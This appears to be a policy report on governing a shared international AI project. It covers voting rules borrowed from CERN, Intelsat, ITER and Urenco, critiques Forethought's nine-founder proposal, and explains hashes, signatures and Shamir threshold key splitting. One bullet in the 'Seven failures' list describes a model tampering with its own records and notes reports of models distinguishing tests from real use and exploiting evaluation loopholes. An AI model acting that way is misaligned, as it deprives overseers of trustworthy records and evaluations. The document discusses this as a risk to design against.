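# Shared international AI projects: governing them with tamper-evident logs and threshold approval

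## What a shared international AI project is and what its controls must do

A shared international AI project ("shared project" for short) is an organisation through which several states jointly fund, oversee and use the training or deployment of an AI model. States might want one because it splits the cost, or because none wants another to own such a model outright. Proposals usually borrow from an older joint venture. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) considers a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares its US-led allied partnership to the Joint Strike Fighter, a military aircraft programme with one lead contractor and subcontractors from the participating countries. Seven European states have launched a non-profit laboratory that plans to use pooled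 public computing time, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*.

### A joint project and a limiting treaty

A different kind of agreement, a limiting treaty, leaves every state with its own laboratories and only limits what they may do there. Most proposals set a threshold for the size of a training run (the computation that produces a model), measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed these proposals and found thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. The states that sign such a treaty own nothing together, and the difficulty for each is finding out whether the others are complying.

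How hard that is depends on the kind of agreement. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues sorted possible AI agreements into five families and judged how well states could check compliance with each. They rated agreements to pool resources toward a common goal as verifiable today. They rated rules about what states compute in their own data centres as not verifiable today, and verifiable only after five years of serious effort. They reason that a joint institution tends to give its members enough information to show that nobody is misusing the pool, whereas no state can reliably see what another state's computers are doing.

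The first rating is probably a little generous for a project that builds a powerful model. It relies on institutions that, as Harack and colleagues concede, mostly handled low-stakes matters, though they list the European Coal and Steel Community among the exceptions. Money and chips are also easier to account for than a finished model, which a member could copy and take home.

Some designs combine the two kinds of agreement. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a single joint laboratory for advanced AI and a ban on training runs above a set size anywhere else, which the signatory states would impose on their cloud-computing providers. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that equals or surpasses people at almost all cognitive tasks.) Without the ban, the joint laboratory would not restrain its members, since each could keep a larger one at home. But the ban also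 creates the same problem as a limiting treaty, because members have to inspect one another outside the project's own data centres, where they can no longer demand whatever records they like.

### Weights are easy to copy and chips are not

A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. The model passes text or images through layers of simple processing units, and each weight sets how strongly one unit acts on another. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers train a model by running it on billions or trillions of examples, while an algorithm adjusts the weights to correct its mistakes. The first and largest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. "Compute" refers to these chips and the software and data centres that support them. Deployment means putting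 the finished model to use, whether by the public or internally by the developer's own staff. For a project among states, internal use may well be the more sensitive of the two.

Most of the expense comes before the model is finished. RAND (2024), a non-profit research organisation's study of how to protect weights, cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. It estimates that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words.

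Copying a model takes even fewer resources. The European Commission has picked a consortium to build a model with more than 400 billion parameters (roughly, weights), according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation*. Assuming two bytes per parameter and a ten-gigabit-per-second connection, the file would be at least 800 gigabytes and take about eleven minutes to transfer. The copy works as well as the original, which stays in place, so nothing is missing afterwards. Nobody can recall a copy once it is taken, and RAND counts at least one case in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

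Model weights can run to terabytes, which makes their theft somewhat easier to catch than theft of the architecture, the model's much smaller structural plan. RAND points out that an engineer can memorize the architecture and leave with it.

Unlike model weights, chips can't be copied in minutes, and a thief without enough chips can't run stolen weights. Scholefield and colleagues quote a description of compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", meaning that inspectors can find it, sellers can withhold it, and both can count it. Harack and colleagues conclude that states can control compute more easily than data or algorithms, the other inputs to AI. This is why so many designs place their controls on the hardware.

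This control may weaken over time. Developers are learning to spread a training run over several smaller data centres. They can also use distillation, which trains one model on the answers of a stronger one and so transfers some of its ability without moving its weights. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have made highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples.

### Hash, encryption and digital signature

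The controls rest on three pieces of cryptography, all of them simple enough to try at a desk.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns a file of any practical length into 64 characters. The word "hello" gives a fingerprint that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello", with a capital, gives one that begins 185f8db3. The same file always produces the same hash, and nobody can feasibly find a different file that shares it. So a member that wrote down the hash of the weights on Monday can tell on Friday whether it is looking at the same weights, without having kept a copy. (A hash does not hide a short message, though. If the file is a vote, anyone can hash "yes" and "no" and compare.)

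Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Suppose the message is 471 and the key, chosen at random, is 952. The sender adds them digit by digit and drops the tens: 4 + 9 gives 3, 7 + 5 gives 2, and 1 + 2 gives 3, so the scrambled message is 323. Anyone with the key can subtract it to recover 471, but to anyone else all thousand possible messages are equally likely. This toy version needs a new key as long as the message each time. Practical methods can encrypt an enormous file with a 32-byte key, so the members can protect terabytes of stored weights by guarding only the key, which they can divide among themselves. But chips normally need the weights unscrambled to compute with them, so the weights are exposed during use unless the chip itself keeps intruders out.

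A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular secret key approved a specific message. Suppose Japan publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps the number 7 secret. To approve proposal 4, it computes 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33 and publishes the remainder, 16. Anyone can check this signature with the public numbers by computing 16³ = 4,096 and dividing by 33. The remainder is 4, so the signature fits proposal 4 and no other on the list. The secret is easy to work out when the numbers are this small, but nobody knows a practical way to do it on existing computers with numbers of about six hundred digits. A signature cannot show whether the key's owner was willing or whether someone had stolen the key.

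### Seven failures to withstand

From here on, this report uses the design in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, because a concrete example makes the dangers easier to see. Forethought, a research organisation, published the note in January 2026 and describes it as work in progress. Nine founding members (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would spread the project's data centres over several of their countries, with half of the computing power in the United States. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a part, so that the weights could be unlocked only if two thirds of the founders, six of the nine, agreed.

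Its controls, or those of any similar project, would have to hold up against the following.

- A host state seizes the data centre. Forethought has the United States in mind here, taking full control once the project has built AGI, and proposes kill switches that the leadership of every founding member can reach. A host has the building, the power supply and as much time with the hardware as it likes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers weights that only certain chips can decrypt, and judges the method unlikely to survive physical attack unless the makers harden those chips substantially.

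- A member trains in secret. Forethought's draft treaty requires approval for any run above 10²⁷ FLOP outside the project. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* offers some comfort: the more each member has sunk into the joint effort, the less likely it is to be hiding a second one of similar size. But a hidden project may not need to be of similar size, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips.

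- An insider copies the weights. Building a large model takes many teams, so many people end up with access, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) observes. Its first defence is to give access only to those who need it and only for as long as they need it. In a shared project some of those people may also get a telephone call from their own government.

- An outsider steals them. RAND's study identifies 38 distinct lines of attack, by Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from the company whose chief executive co-wrote it, and considers attackers from opportunistic criminals up to nation-states. In a scenario from *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a state steals a powerful model and runs it before anyone has put proper safeguards in place. Forethought admits that bringing in more countries could make security harder.

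- A bloc captures the vote. In Forethought's design the bloc can be a single country, since the United States holds 52 per cent of the votes and most decisions need only a simple majority. Major decisions need more than that, and there the worry is pressure on the smaller founders.

- The members deadlock. Forethought prefers a coalition to a UN-led project partly because a coalition is less exposed to stalemate in the Security Council. It is tempting to treat deadlock as the safe outcome, in which nothing happens. If the disagreement is over whether to switch off a model already in use, though, the model keeps running. The members have to settle in advance what happens when they cannot decide.

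- The model tampers with its own records. This is the least familiar item, and the evidence for it is indirect. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more prone to tell tests from real use and to find loopholes in evaluations. A model that writes and runs code on the machines where the project keeps its records has roughly the opportunities of a dishonest administrator.

### Threshold approval and a tamper-evident log

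Threshold approval is one of the two main protections against these failures. It prevents important actions until enough members agree, and the mathematics enforces this because there is no working key until enough members contribute their parts. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes a stricter arrangement called "shared model governance", in which a model trains or runs only if all parties agree. Requiring unanimity protects very well against control by a bloc but very poorly against deadlock. If any *t* of *n* members can approve an action, any *n* − *t* + 1 can block it. The two numbers always add up to *n* + 1, so changing the threshold can't make both capture and deadlock harder. In the nine-founder example, counting founders equally, six can approve an action and four can block it. Raising the threshold to nine would let any one founder block, while lowering it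 to five would let a bare majority open the weights.

Even with a well-chosen threshold, approval alone leaves several gaps. Six founders may approve a training run on one dataset while technicians at the site use another. Once the weights are unencrypted in a chip's memory, anyone who can read that memory can copy them without anyone's key. And a member can train a model on its own chips at home without the project's keys.

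The second idea is a tamper-evident log, a record built so that nobody can later deny what was entered in it. An entry might be a signed approval, the hash of a data set or the start time of a training run. The members keep hashes that stop matching if anyone alters an old entry. The log cannot prevent anyone from acting, and a government determined to seize a data centre is unlikely to be deterred by a record of the seizure. The log also preserves false entries along with true ones, and it omits anything that nobody entered.

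Used together, tamper-evident logs and threshold approval partly make up for each other's weaknesses. Members can refuse to contribute their key shares until a request is in the log, so that every use of the keys leaves a record they can check before approving anything else. The log may still not match what the machines did.

These dependencies set the order of the design work. The founders first choose a legal form and a voting rule, because these determine the number of keys and the threshold. Next they split the keys, and then they make training, weights and deployment depend on them, because otherwise the keys control nothing. After that they set up the log, and then checks that its entries match what the computers did. The last step is inspection between states that distrust each other, which can draw on decades of nuclear inspection.

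## Choosing the legal form and the voting rule

States have pooled money for expensive machines before, so the founders of a shared AI project can draw on existing treaties. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of case studies of older institutions, advises against picking one of them as the model for AI and suggests comparing the functions each performs. Treaty drafters can likewise take a voting rule from one organisation and an ownership rule from another. Possible sources include CERN, which runs particle accelerators near Geneva; Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites; ITER, which is building an experimental fusion reactor in the south of France; and Urenco, which enriches uranium for power stations using centrifuges whose design its governments keep secret.

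### Who votes, and with what weight

Under CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), each member state contributes according to its national income but has one vote regardless of how much it pays. A simple majority settles ordinary matters. Starting a new accelerator programme, setting the scale of contributions or appointing a director-general requires the votes of two thirds of all member states, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against. Admitting a new member requires the approval of every member state. A state can stay out of some programmes, in which case it doesn't pay for them and mostly doesn't vote on them. A state that falls about two years behind on its payments loses its vote.

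It would be hard to persuade the United States to accept equal votes. In a project with nine founders, it would have one vote in nine while probably supplying more than half the money.

Intelsat counted traffic instead. As Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts, the interim agreements of 1964 set each member's vote by its expected use of the satellites, estimated from international telephone calls. That gave the United States 60.1 per cent. Long domestic calls, to places such as Hawaii and Guam, also counted and pushed the American share up. New members could take no more than 17 per cent between them, and Forethought gives 50.5 per cent as the level below which the American share could never fall. (The figures don't quite fit together. A share of 60.1 per cent, cut by 17 per cent, comes to 49.9. A starting share of 61 per cent would come to 50.6,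 so 60.1 may be a slip.)

Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent, which meant winning over at least some Europeans. For budgets, contracts, launches and satellites, the extra votes needed fell to 8.5 per cent if sixty days passed without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 per cent, so the Europeans alone could delay a launch for two months but could not stop it. Most decisions were unanimous, perhaps because everyone knew that holdouts could eventually be outvoted.

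An approval threshold that falls over time is a good way to break deadlocks over purchases, but it would be a bad way to decide whether to release a model's weights, because the side that wanted release would only have to wait.

ITER's seven members are China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia, the United States and Euratom, the European Union's atomic energy community. Their agreement, published with the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006), requires unanimity for twelve of the council's powers, including setting the total budget, changing the split of costs and choosing the director-general. On other matters the members seek consensus and, if they fail, decide by votes weighted to reflect their contributions. Euratom, as host, must also consent to decisions about safety and licensing.

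ITER must obey French nuclear law, and in early 2022 France's nuclear safety regulator withheld permission to continue assembling the reactor vessel. A host state could similarly delay a shared AI project's data centre over its power supply or building permit, without casting a vote.

Urenco is a company owned one third by the British government, one third by the Dutch government and one third by two German utilities. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed to cooperate on centrifuges in the Treaty of Almelo in 1970, and a joint committee of the three governments oversees the company. The committee decides unanimously on exports, secrecy and transfers of the technology, so any one government can block the transfer of the centrifuge design to someone new, while the shareholders can run a fairly ordinary business.

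### Who owns the results

CERN mostly avoids the question of ownership by publishing. Its convention obliges it to make its results generally available and to have "no concern with work for military requirements". A member that leaves therefore takes no results that the rest of the world doesn't already have. An AI project couldn't do the same with its weights, because publishing them would permanently give everyone the model. The military exclusion would also be harder to adopt than it is for CERN, because a model that is good at planning or writing code is useful to an army whatever its makers intended, while colliding protons has little military use.

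Intelsat's members got free access to its inventions and technical data. They also got contracts in proportion to their investment, but only if their prices and quality were competitive. Satellites also had military uses, for which the armed forces built their own classified systems. Forethought notes that American arms-export rules then made it hard for Intelsat to obtain technical information from those systems. In an AI project, the military and civilian versions might be the same model, so it would be harder to keep them in separate organisations.

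ITER's members own what they invent while making their parts of the reactor, and license it free to one another for publicly funded fusion research. This works because nobody expects to sell fusion power soon.

Urenco's centrifuge design is the closest of these to a set of weights, because it is valuable mainly while few people have it and a person can copy it. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist working for a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, which used them to enrich uranium for nuclear weapons. The three governments could veto transfers, but this didn't stop Khan because he took the designs without requesting approval.

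Urenco's owners later let a French enrichment plant use the same centrifuges as "black boxes", which its operator can run without learning how to make them. A shared AI project could likewise let members send questions to the model without giving them the weights. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* considers both this arrangement and a riskier one, in which the project sends the weights to a licensed body in each country and somebody has to keep checking that the body hasn't copied them.

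### Why Intelsat was fast and ITER was slow

The United States passed its satellite law in August 1962. Intelsat's members signed their agreements in 1964, the first satellite went up in April 1965, and the network covered every inhabited continent by 1969. ITER's members signed their agreement in 2006, hoping to start the reactor in about 2016 for roughly €5 billion. In 2024 the organisation proposed a new schedule that starts research in 2034 and full fusion operation in 2039, and estimated the extra cost at €5 billion.

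The difference is partly technical, because engineers already knew how to build a communications satellite, while nobody had built a fusion reactor of ITER's size. But the agreements also contributed. ITER's members contribute largely by supplying components. According to Law Insider's *The ITER Project Clause Samples*, Europe covers almost half of the construction costs and the other six members split the rest equally, or about 9 per cent each. Factories on three continents therefore make components that have to fit together, and the council can't reassign a component from one country to another unless the countries concerned agree. When costs rise, each member can also refuse to approve a larger total budget.

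Intelsat had a small group of negotiators and a single manager, COMSAT, a private company created by the US government. COMSAT bought satellites from whichever contractor offered the best terms. This arrangement let Intelsat move quickly, but the other members had to accept that an American company ran the system for its first fifteen years.

An AI project could probably accept contributions in kind more easily than ITER, because chips are standard products. A thousand extra chips from one member are easier to integrate than a one-off segment of a reactor vessel.

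The location of the data centres may cause more arguments than the parts in them. CERN had this problem with a large accelerator. Britain declined in 1968 to help pay for it, and the remaining members argued over which country should host it. They approved it only in 1971, after the planners moved it next to the existing laboratory in Geneva. A data centre is worth at least as much to its host as an accelerator, and possibly much more if the host takes sole control of it.

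### The nine-founder proposal in full

Forethought calls its proposed organisation "Intelsat for AGI". Five of the nine founders are English-speaking countries that already share sensitive intelligence, and the other four supply things the chip industry can't do without. Although Taiwan is important to chipmaking, the proposal leaves it out of the founding group in the hope of making China more likely to join later as an ordinary member.

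Founders and other investors would own the organisation through equity, and countries would vote in proportion to their shares. The United States would get 52 per cent and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. The proposal reserves 10 per cent for countries in good standing, half divided equally among them and half by population. The remaining 23 per cent would be sold in stages to new members, which could be states or companies, though companies would have no vote. Every country that has supplied more than 1 per cent of the investment would have a seat on a board of governors.

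That 1 per cent cutoff may exclude New Zealand, one of the founders. If the eight smaller founders split their 15 per cent in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would hold about 0.2 per cent, because its economy is a little over 1 per cent of the eight combined.

A non-member country is in good standing if it has neither trained very large models without permission nor attacked a member. It can then buy restricted access to the project's models and trade in AI products, and members promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. Countries that are not in good standing lose all AI-related trade.

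The organisation would own the models but hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build them. Forethought wants half of the computing power to be outside the United States, but the draft treaty only requires that half to be "on the territory of a Founding Member country or countries". Read literally, this would allow it to be in the United States too.

A member that wanted approval to train a model above the 10²⁷ FLOP limit at home would have to accept oversight to verify that the model isn't gaining the ability to automate AI research. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* estimates that training GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would make the limit about fifty times that amount. The organisation could change the limit as algorithms improve.

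The draft treaty reserves the following for a two-thirds majority:

- which company builds the models
- what limits to place on the rules and values the model follows, for example to prevent loyalty to one country or one person
- when to deploy a model
- when to release a model's weights
- whether to pass intellectual property to private companies
- whether to turn away a willing new member
- whether a non-member is in good standing
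- amendments to the treaty
- enforcement of the organisation's agreements

The project's responsible scaling policy, which sets the safety measures for more capable models, also needs two thirds.

This list should also include starting a training run, setting the annual budget and approving large runs outside the project. The last is the worst omission, because the United States, with 52 per cent of the vote, could license its own companies to train above the line, or raise the line until they no longer needed a licence. If the other members objected, they would have to vote for enforcement, which needs two thirds, so the United States could block it. Adding outside runs to the list would help, though not as much as barring applicants from voting on their own licences.

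### Can the United States pass a major decision alone?

If every share carries a vote, the United States can't pass a decision alone. It has 52 per cent of the votes and needs two thirds, so it is 14.7 points short. The other founders have 15 points between them. All nine founders voting together would pass a decision with a third of a point to spare, which gives even a small founder a good deal of leverage if no outside country joins in. Everyone except the United States adds up to 48 per cent, so they can't pass anything without it.

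But companies can't vote, and the result changes if the organisation counts only voting shares. If companies buy the whole 23 per cent, the United States has 52 of the 77 voting shares, or 67.5 per cent, and can pass major decisions alone. The same is true on the first day, before anyone has bought those shares, as long as unsold shares don't vote either.

It is also unclear whether the reserved 10 per cent carries votes. Forethought gives it to countries that may not be members, yet lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership. The arithmetic for the main possibilities follows.

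| Which shares carry votes | Voting shares | American part | Can the US reach two thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100 | 52.0% | No |
| All but the reserved 10, with countries buying the whole 23 | 90 | 57.8% | No |
| All but the 23, because companies hold them or nobody has bought them | 77 | 67.5% | Yes |
| Only the founders' shares | 67 | 77.6% | Yes |

The United States loses sole control once there are more than 78 voting shares, because its 52 shares are exactly two thirds of 78. To reach that point, other countries have to buy just over one of the 23 points if the reserved shares carry votes, and more than eleven if they don't.

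Under a second test in Forethought's summary, a major decision also needs the agreement of two thirds of the founders, counted one each. The United States would then need five other founders to agree no matter who bought the shares, and New Zealand would count for as much as Japan. The draft treaty omits this test, probably by oversight. States would sign the treaty rather than the summary, so unless the test is added, the allies would have a good chance of a check on the United States but no guarantee.

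The draft would set up an interim arrangement, to be replaced within five years of the arrival of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Intelsat also began with an interim arrangement, and its smaller members got the changes they had waited for. The definitive agreements of 1973 capped the American vote at 40 per cent and took management away from COMSAT. Intelsat later lost business to regional satellites and fibre-optic cables, and became a private company in 2001.

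The allies accepted poor terms in 1964 because everyone, including the American negotiators, expected the American lead to shrink. An AI lead might grow instead, and Forethought acknowledges that the United States would then be less willing to give up later influence in exchange for early control. Allies would therefore be wise to treat the interim terms as permanent.

### For and against a joint project

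The main reason for a joint project is to keep any one government from controlling the most powerful AI alone. Forethought argues that a coalition of democracies is less likely to turn authoritarian than a single democracy, because each member fears the others and will demand checks, and because few democratic leaders want to be dictators. One such leader would put a country acting alone at risk of authoritarianism, but in a coalition the median leader matters more.

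But a joint project also concentrates power. It replaces several competing companies with one organisation and asks everybody else to stop. Forethought counts this among its main hesitations. The argument from coalitions also depends on the leader in the middle having some influence. If one member can pass every decision alone, the other members have mostly helped to pay for that member's monopoly.

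Some of the same checks might work inside a single country. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) takes no position on whether AI development should be centralised, but proposes that a US government project should answer to a board of technical experts, which Congress would authorise to reject decisions such as training a new model. Such a board would be much quicker to set up than a treaty, but the government that created it could also abolish it, whereas a treaty partner such as Japan would remain independent of that government.

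Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if the growth in computing continues. If founders and buyers pay in proportion to their shares, and the countries receiving the reserved 10 per cent pay nothing, the United States would pay 52/90 of the cost, or 58 per cent, and the other founders together about 17 per cent. The United States would save about $420 billion compared with paying for a trillion-dollar run alone. But Forethought also wants the project's runs to be three or ten times as large as they would be otherwise, and the United States would pay more for its share of a run three times the size than for the whole of the original.

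Access to chips may be a better reason for Washington to share. The United States did not depend on its allies' technology to build satellites, but it depends on a Dutch company, ASML, for the machines that make advanced chips and on Taiwan to manufacture them. Forethought suggests that allies could threaten to withhold these supplies from a purely American project. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* goes further and imagines the allies building a model without the United States, but doubts that Japan or South Korea would risk the American defence guarantee to do so. The same doubt applies to the threats Forethought suggests.

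Supporters also hope that a shared project would reduce racing. By pooling the chips and talent of nine countries, it might get far enough ahead to pause for a few months when it reached something dangerous. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* adds that a rival would have less reason to fear a surprise attack, because the United States would first have to secretly persuade its allies to agree to one.

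Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, replies that a joint project would not stop companies or other countries from competing with it. The Soviet Union, for example, set up a rival to Intelsat. Forethought concedes that leaving China out could lead to a race or a conflict. It also concedes that larger training runs would bring AGI sooner, but would accept this in exchange for more control over the final stages. That trade makes sense only if the project has a large lead, because if China is a few months behind, the project will have sped up AI development and still be unable to pause.

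The objections to a shared project are that it would be slow and prone to leaks. Bostrom doubts that an organisation modelled on CERN could keep up with a company. Forethought's answer is to have companies build the AI and let a simple majority make routine decisions. This would probably work, as it did for Intelsat, and routine decisions would be fast because the United States would be making them.

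Bostrom asks how an international laboratory would prevent espionage when its staff would come from all over the world and might have diplomatic protections. CERN and ITER both forbid their staff to take instructions from any government. A new laboratory could easily adopt the same rule, but compliance is nearly impossible to check.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* answers that the United States already shares military secrets with these allies, and that its security services could guard the project's data centres. It also brings up Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British citizen who was perhaps the most important Soviet spy on the American atomic bomb project. Several of the other spies were American. The danger probably depends more on how many people have access than on how many nationalities are involved, and a joint project is likely to have more of both.

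The case for a joint project is fairly strong if the alternative is one government building AGI by itself, provided the treaty includes the founders' count. It is much weaker if the alternative is several well-regulated companies. Forethought's preference for a joint project is also tentative.

### Open global investment and the allied partnership

Bostrom would rather leave AI to companies and let investors worldwide buy shares. In one version, a single American company, "AGI Corp", would sell shares to anyone, including the governments of rival powers, perhaps capping any one country's stake at 20 per cent. The United States would promise, ideally by treaty, not to nationalise the company or impose punitive taxes on it. The company would spread its data centres over several countries so that no government could seize them all.

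A company can rely on existing property law, and courts have long protected shareholders. A new treaty organisation would take years to set up, and nobody could be sure how it would behave under strain. Wealthy and influential people in many countries, including the United States, would own part of the company and would fight to keep it from being confiscated.

Bostrom also argues that this would be fairer than an American national project. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 when one person owns everything. Ownership of the national project scores 0.96, even if all Americans are assumed to have equal stakes. He estimates that worldwide ownership of shares scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, so the gap is small.

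It also measures wealth, which may have little to do with control. In Bostrom's example, three classes of share have equal rights to profit but carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If the company issued one 1,000-vote share for every 1,000 one-vote shares, and no 10-vote shares, the holders of the 1,000-vote shares would have half the votes and a thousandth of the profits. Bostrom hopes the votes would be spread widely, but the structure doesn't ensure it.

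The bigger difficulty is the host country's power over the company. AGI Corp would have to obey American law, and Bostrom considers it an advantage that the United States could block a dangerous product or shut down development. But the government could also demand the model for itself, and a foreign shareholder could do little except sue in an American court. Bostrom's further protections include remote kill switches that several countries would operate together. With those installed, open investment would become a shared project funded mostly by private investors.

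The allied partnership gives the host more control. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* models it on the Joint Strike Fighter program, in which partners are placed in three tiers by how much they pay. A partner's tier affects how much technology it receives, which contracts it can bid for and when it gets its aircraft. The paper considers several voting rules for the AI version but predicts that the United States would reject them all for fear of gridlock or of losing a vote, so the United States would make the decisions and its allies could advise, complain or leave.

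The partnership would start small, with one cluster of chips and one training run, and build a larger cluster only if that went well. This is an advantage over asking nine parliaments for a trillion dollars at the outset. (The fighter programme is itself notorious for cost overruns and delays.) The clusters would be in the United States, partly because dividing a training run among distant sites slows it down. The paper cites a 2022 experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train that way. Methods have improved since, but Forethought's plan to keep half the chips abroad, where the United States can't easily take them, may still slow training somewhat.

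The same paper ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five, including legitimacy and resistance to misuse, second on security and last on feasibility. These are one author's judgements, and the ranking on misuse seems too generous because it depends on the allies being able to withdraw. Their threat to do so is much weaker once the model exists and sits in an American data centre. The leading partner can also expel an ally. In 2019 the United States removed Turkey from the fighter programme for buying a Russian air-defence system, although Turkey had helped to pay for the aircraft and made parts for it.

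The legal form limits which technical controls make sense. Dividing a key among nine governments is worthwhile if nine governments have a say, but in the allied partnership only one government does.

### Terms for leaving

The older organisations made leaving harder as the shared property became more valuable. CERN's convention lets a state leave a single programme by giving notice, which takes effect after the following financial year, unless the council has set a minimum period. Leaving CERN altogether works similarly. Spain left in 1969 and rejoined in 1983. Under the 1964 agreement, a member could leave Intelsat with three months' notice.

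ITER's members could not withdraw for the first ten years, and Euratom, the host, can't withdraw at all. A member that withdraws still owes its share of the construction costs. At Urenco, an owner that wants to leave must find a buyer all three governments will accept. The British government announced in 2013 that it planned to sell its one-third stake, but it still owns it.

Forethought's draft treaty has no clause on withdrawal. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may not withdraw from such a treaty unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and then it must give twelve months' notice. In practice nobody can force a government to stay, so a state could leave with no agreement in place on what happens to the data centre.

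A departing founder might take with it project chips on its territory, staff who know how the model works and part of the key to the weights. A sensible withdrawal clause would give the other members time to deal with each of these before the departure takes effect. During a notice period of, for example, a year, the departing state would keep paying but lose its vote on major decisions, the remaining members would replace its part of the key, and inspectors would watch technicians wipe or remove the chips. None of this would help much if the United States left, with half the computing power inside its borders. A clause can make such a departure illegal, but the project would have to rely on controls built into the hardware to stop the United States from using the chips.

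The treaty must also specify how the number of founder votes required changes as founders leave. If it requires two thirds, nine founders need six votes, eight still need six, and seven need five. If it requires a fixed six votes, the rule becomes stricter with every departure. With six founders left, each has a veto, and with five left, nobody can open the weights again.

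## Splitting approval keys among the members

A treaty can require six founders to agree before anyone opens the model's weights, but if one organisation keeps the key, the other founders have to trust it to wait for them. A threshold scheme reduces the need for that trust by dividing a secret key into *n* key shares, one for each member, so that any *t* members can use the key together and fewer than *t* cannot. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979, and it needs little more than school algebra.

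### Shamir's method

Suppose three members want to split the secret number 11 so that any two of them can recover it. A dealer picks another number at random, say 3, and draws the line 11 + 3*x*. The secret is the height of the line at *x* = 0, and each member gets the height at a different point. The dealer does all the arithmetic modulo 17, which means dividing each result by 17 and keeping only the remainder.

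Member 1 gets 11 + 3 = 14. Member 2 gets 11 + 6 = 17, which becomes 0. Member 3 gets 11 + 9 = 20, which becomes 3.

To recover the secret, members 1 and 2 compare their shares. The shares go from 14 to 0, a fall of 14, which is the same as a rise of 3 modulo 17. The secret is one step back from member 1's point, so it is 14 − 3 = 11.

Member 1 alone learns nothing about the secret. For every possible secret from 0 to 16, exactly one line passes through both that secret and member 1's share, so all 17 secrets remain equally likely. No amount of computing power changes this, whereas most cryptography relies on a problem taking too long to solve.

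For a 6-of-9 scheme, the dealer replaces the line with a curve that takes six points to determine (a polynomial of degree five). Real schemes also replace 17 with a prime number more than seventy digits long. Each share is still about as long as the key, roughly 32 bytes.

The method doesn't detect false shares. If member 2 reports 5 instead of 0, the pair will calculate 6, and member 1 won't know that anything is wrong. Member 2 can then combine the 14 it heard from member 1 with its own true share to work out the real secret. The usual remedy is for the dealer to publish disguised versions of the numbers that define the line, which anyone can use to check a share. But the dealer still knows the secret from the start, and whoever collects the shares still learns it.

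### Making a key that nobody has held

*The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) lists what members must trust a dealer to do: choose the key at random, keep it confidential, and delete it after handing out the shares. Nobody else can check that the dealer has deleted the key. In the nine-founder project, the obvious dealer would be the company building the models or the US government, the government the founders most want to restrain.

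Distributed key generation does away with the dealer. Each member draws its own random line and sends every other member one point on it.

| | To member 1 | To member 2 | To member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From member 1, 4 + 6*x* | 10 | 16 | 5 |
| From member 2, 5 + 10*x* | 15 | 8 | 1 |
| From member 3, 2 + 4*x* | 6 | 10 | 14 |
| Total, modulo 17 | 14 | 0 | 3 |

Each member adds up its column. The totals are the same three shares as before, because the three lines add up to 11 + 3*x*. The secret is 4 + 5 + 2 = 11, but nobody has calculated it, and member 1 knows only the 4. One honest member is enough to make the secret unpredictable, provided that all members commit to their lines before seeing anyone else's.

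### Signing and decrypting without assembling the key

If the members had to assemble the key to use it, somebody would have the whole key after the first use. They can avoid this because Shamir's recovery step is a weighted sum, and each member can compute their own term. When members 1 and 3 take part, the weights are 10 and 8. Member 1 computes 10 × 14, which leaves 4 modulo 17, and member 3 computes 8 × 3, which leaves 7. The two results add up to the key, 11.

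A signature requires only the secret multiplied by a number derived from the message. If that number is 5, member 1 multiplies its 4 by 5 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 17, which is 3. Member 3 does the same with its 7 and gets 1. These add up to 4, the same remainder as multiplying the secret, 11, by 5. Anyone could calculate the shares from these answers, so each member adds a random number to its answer to hide its share.

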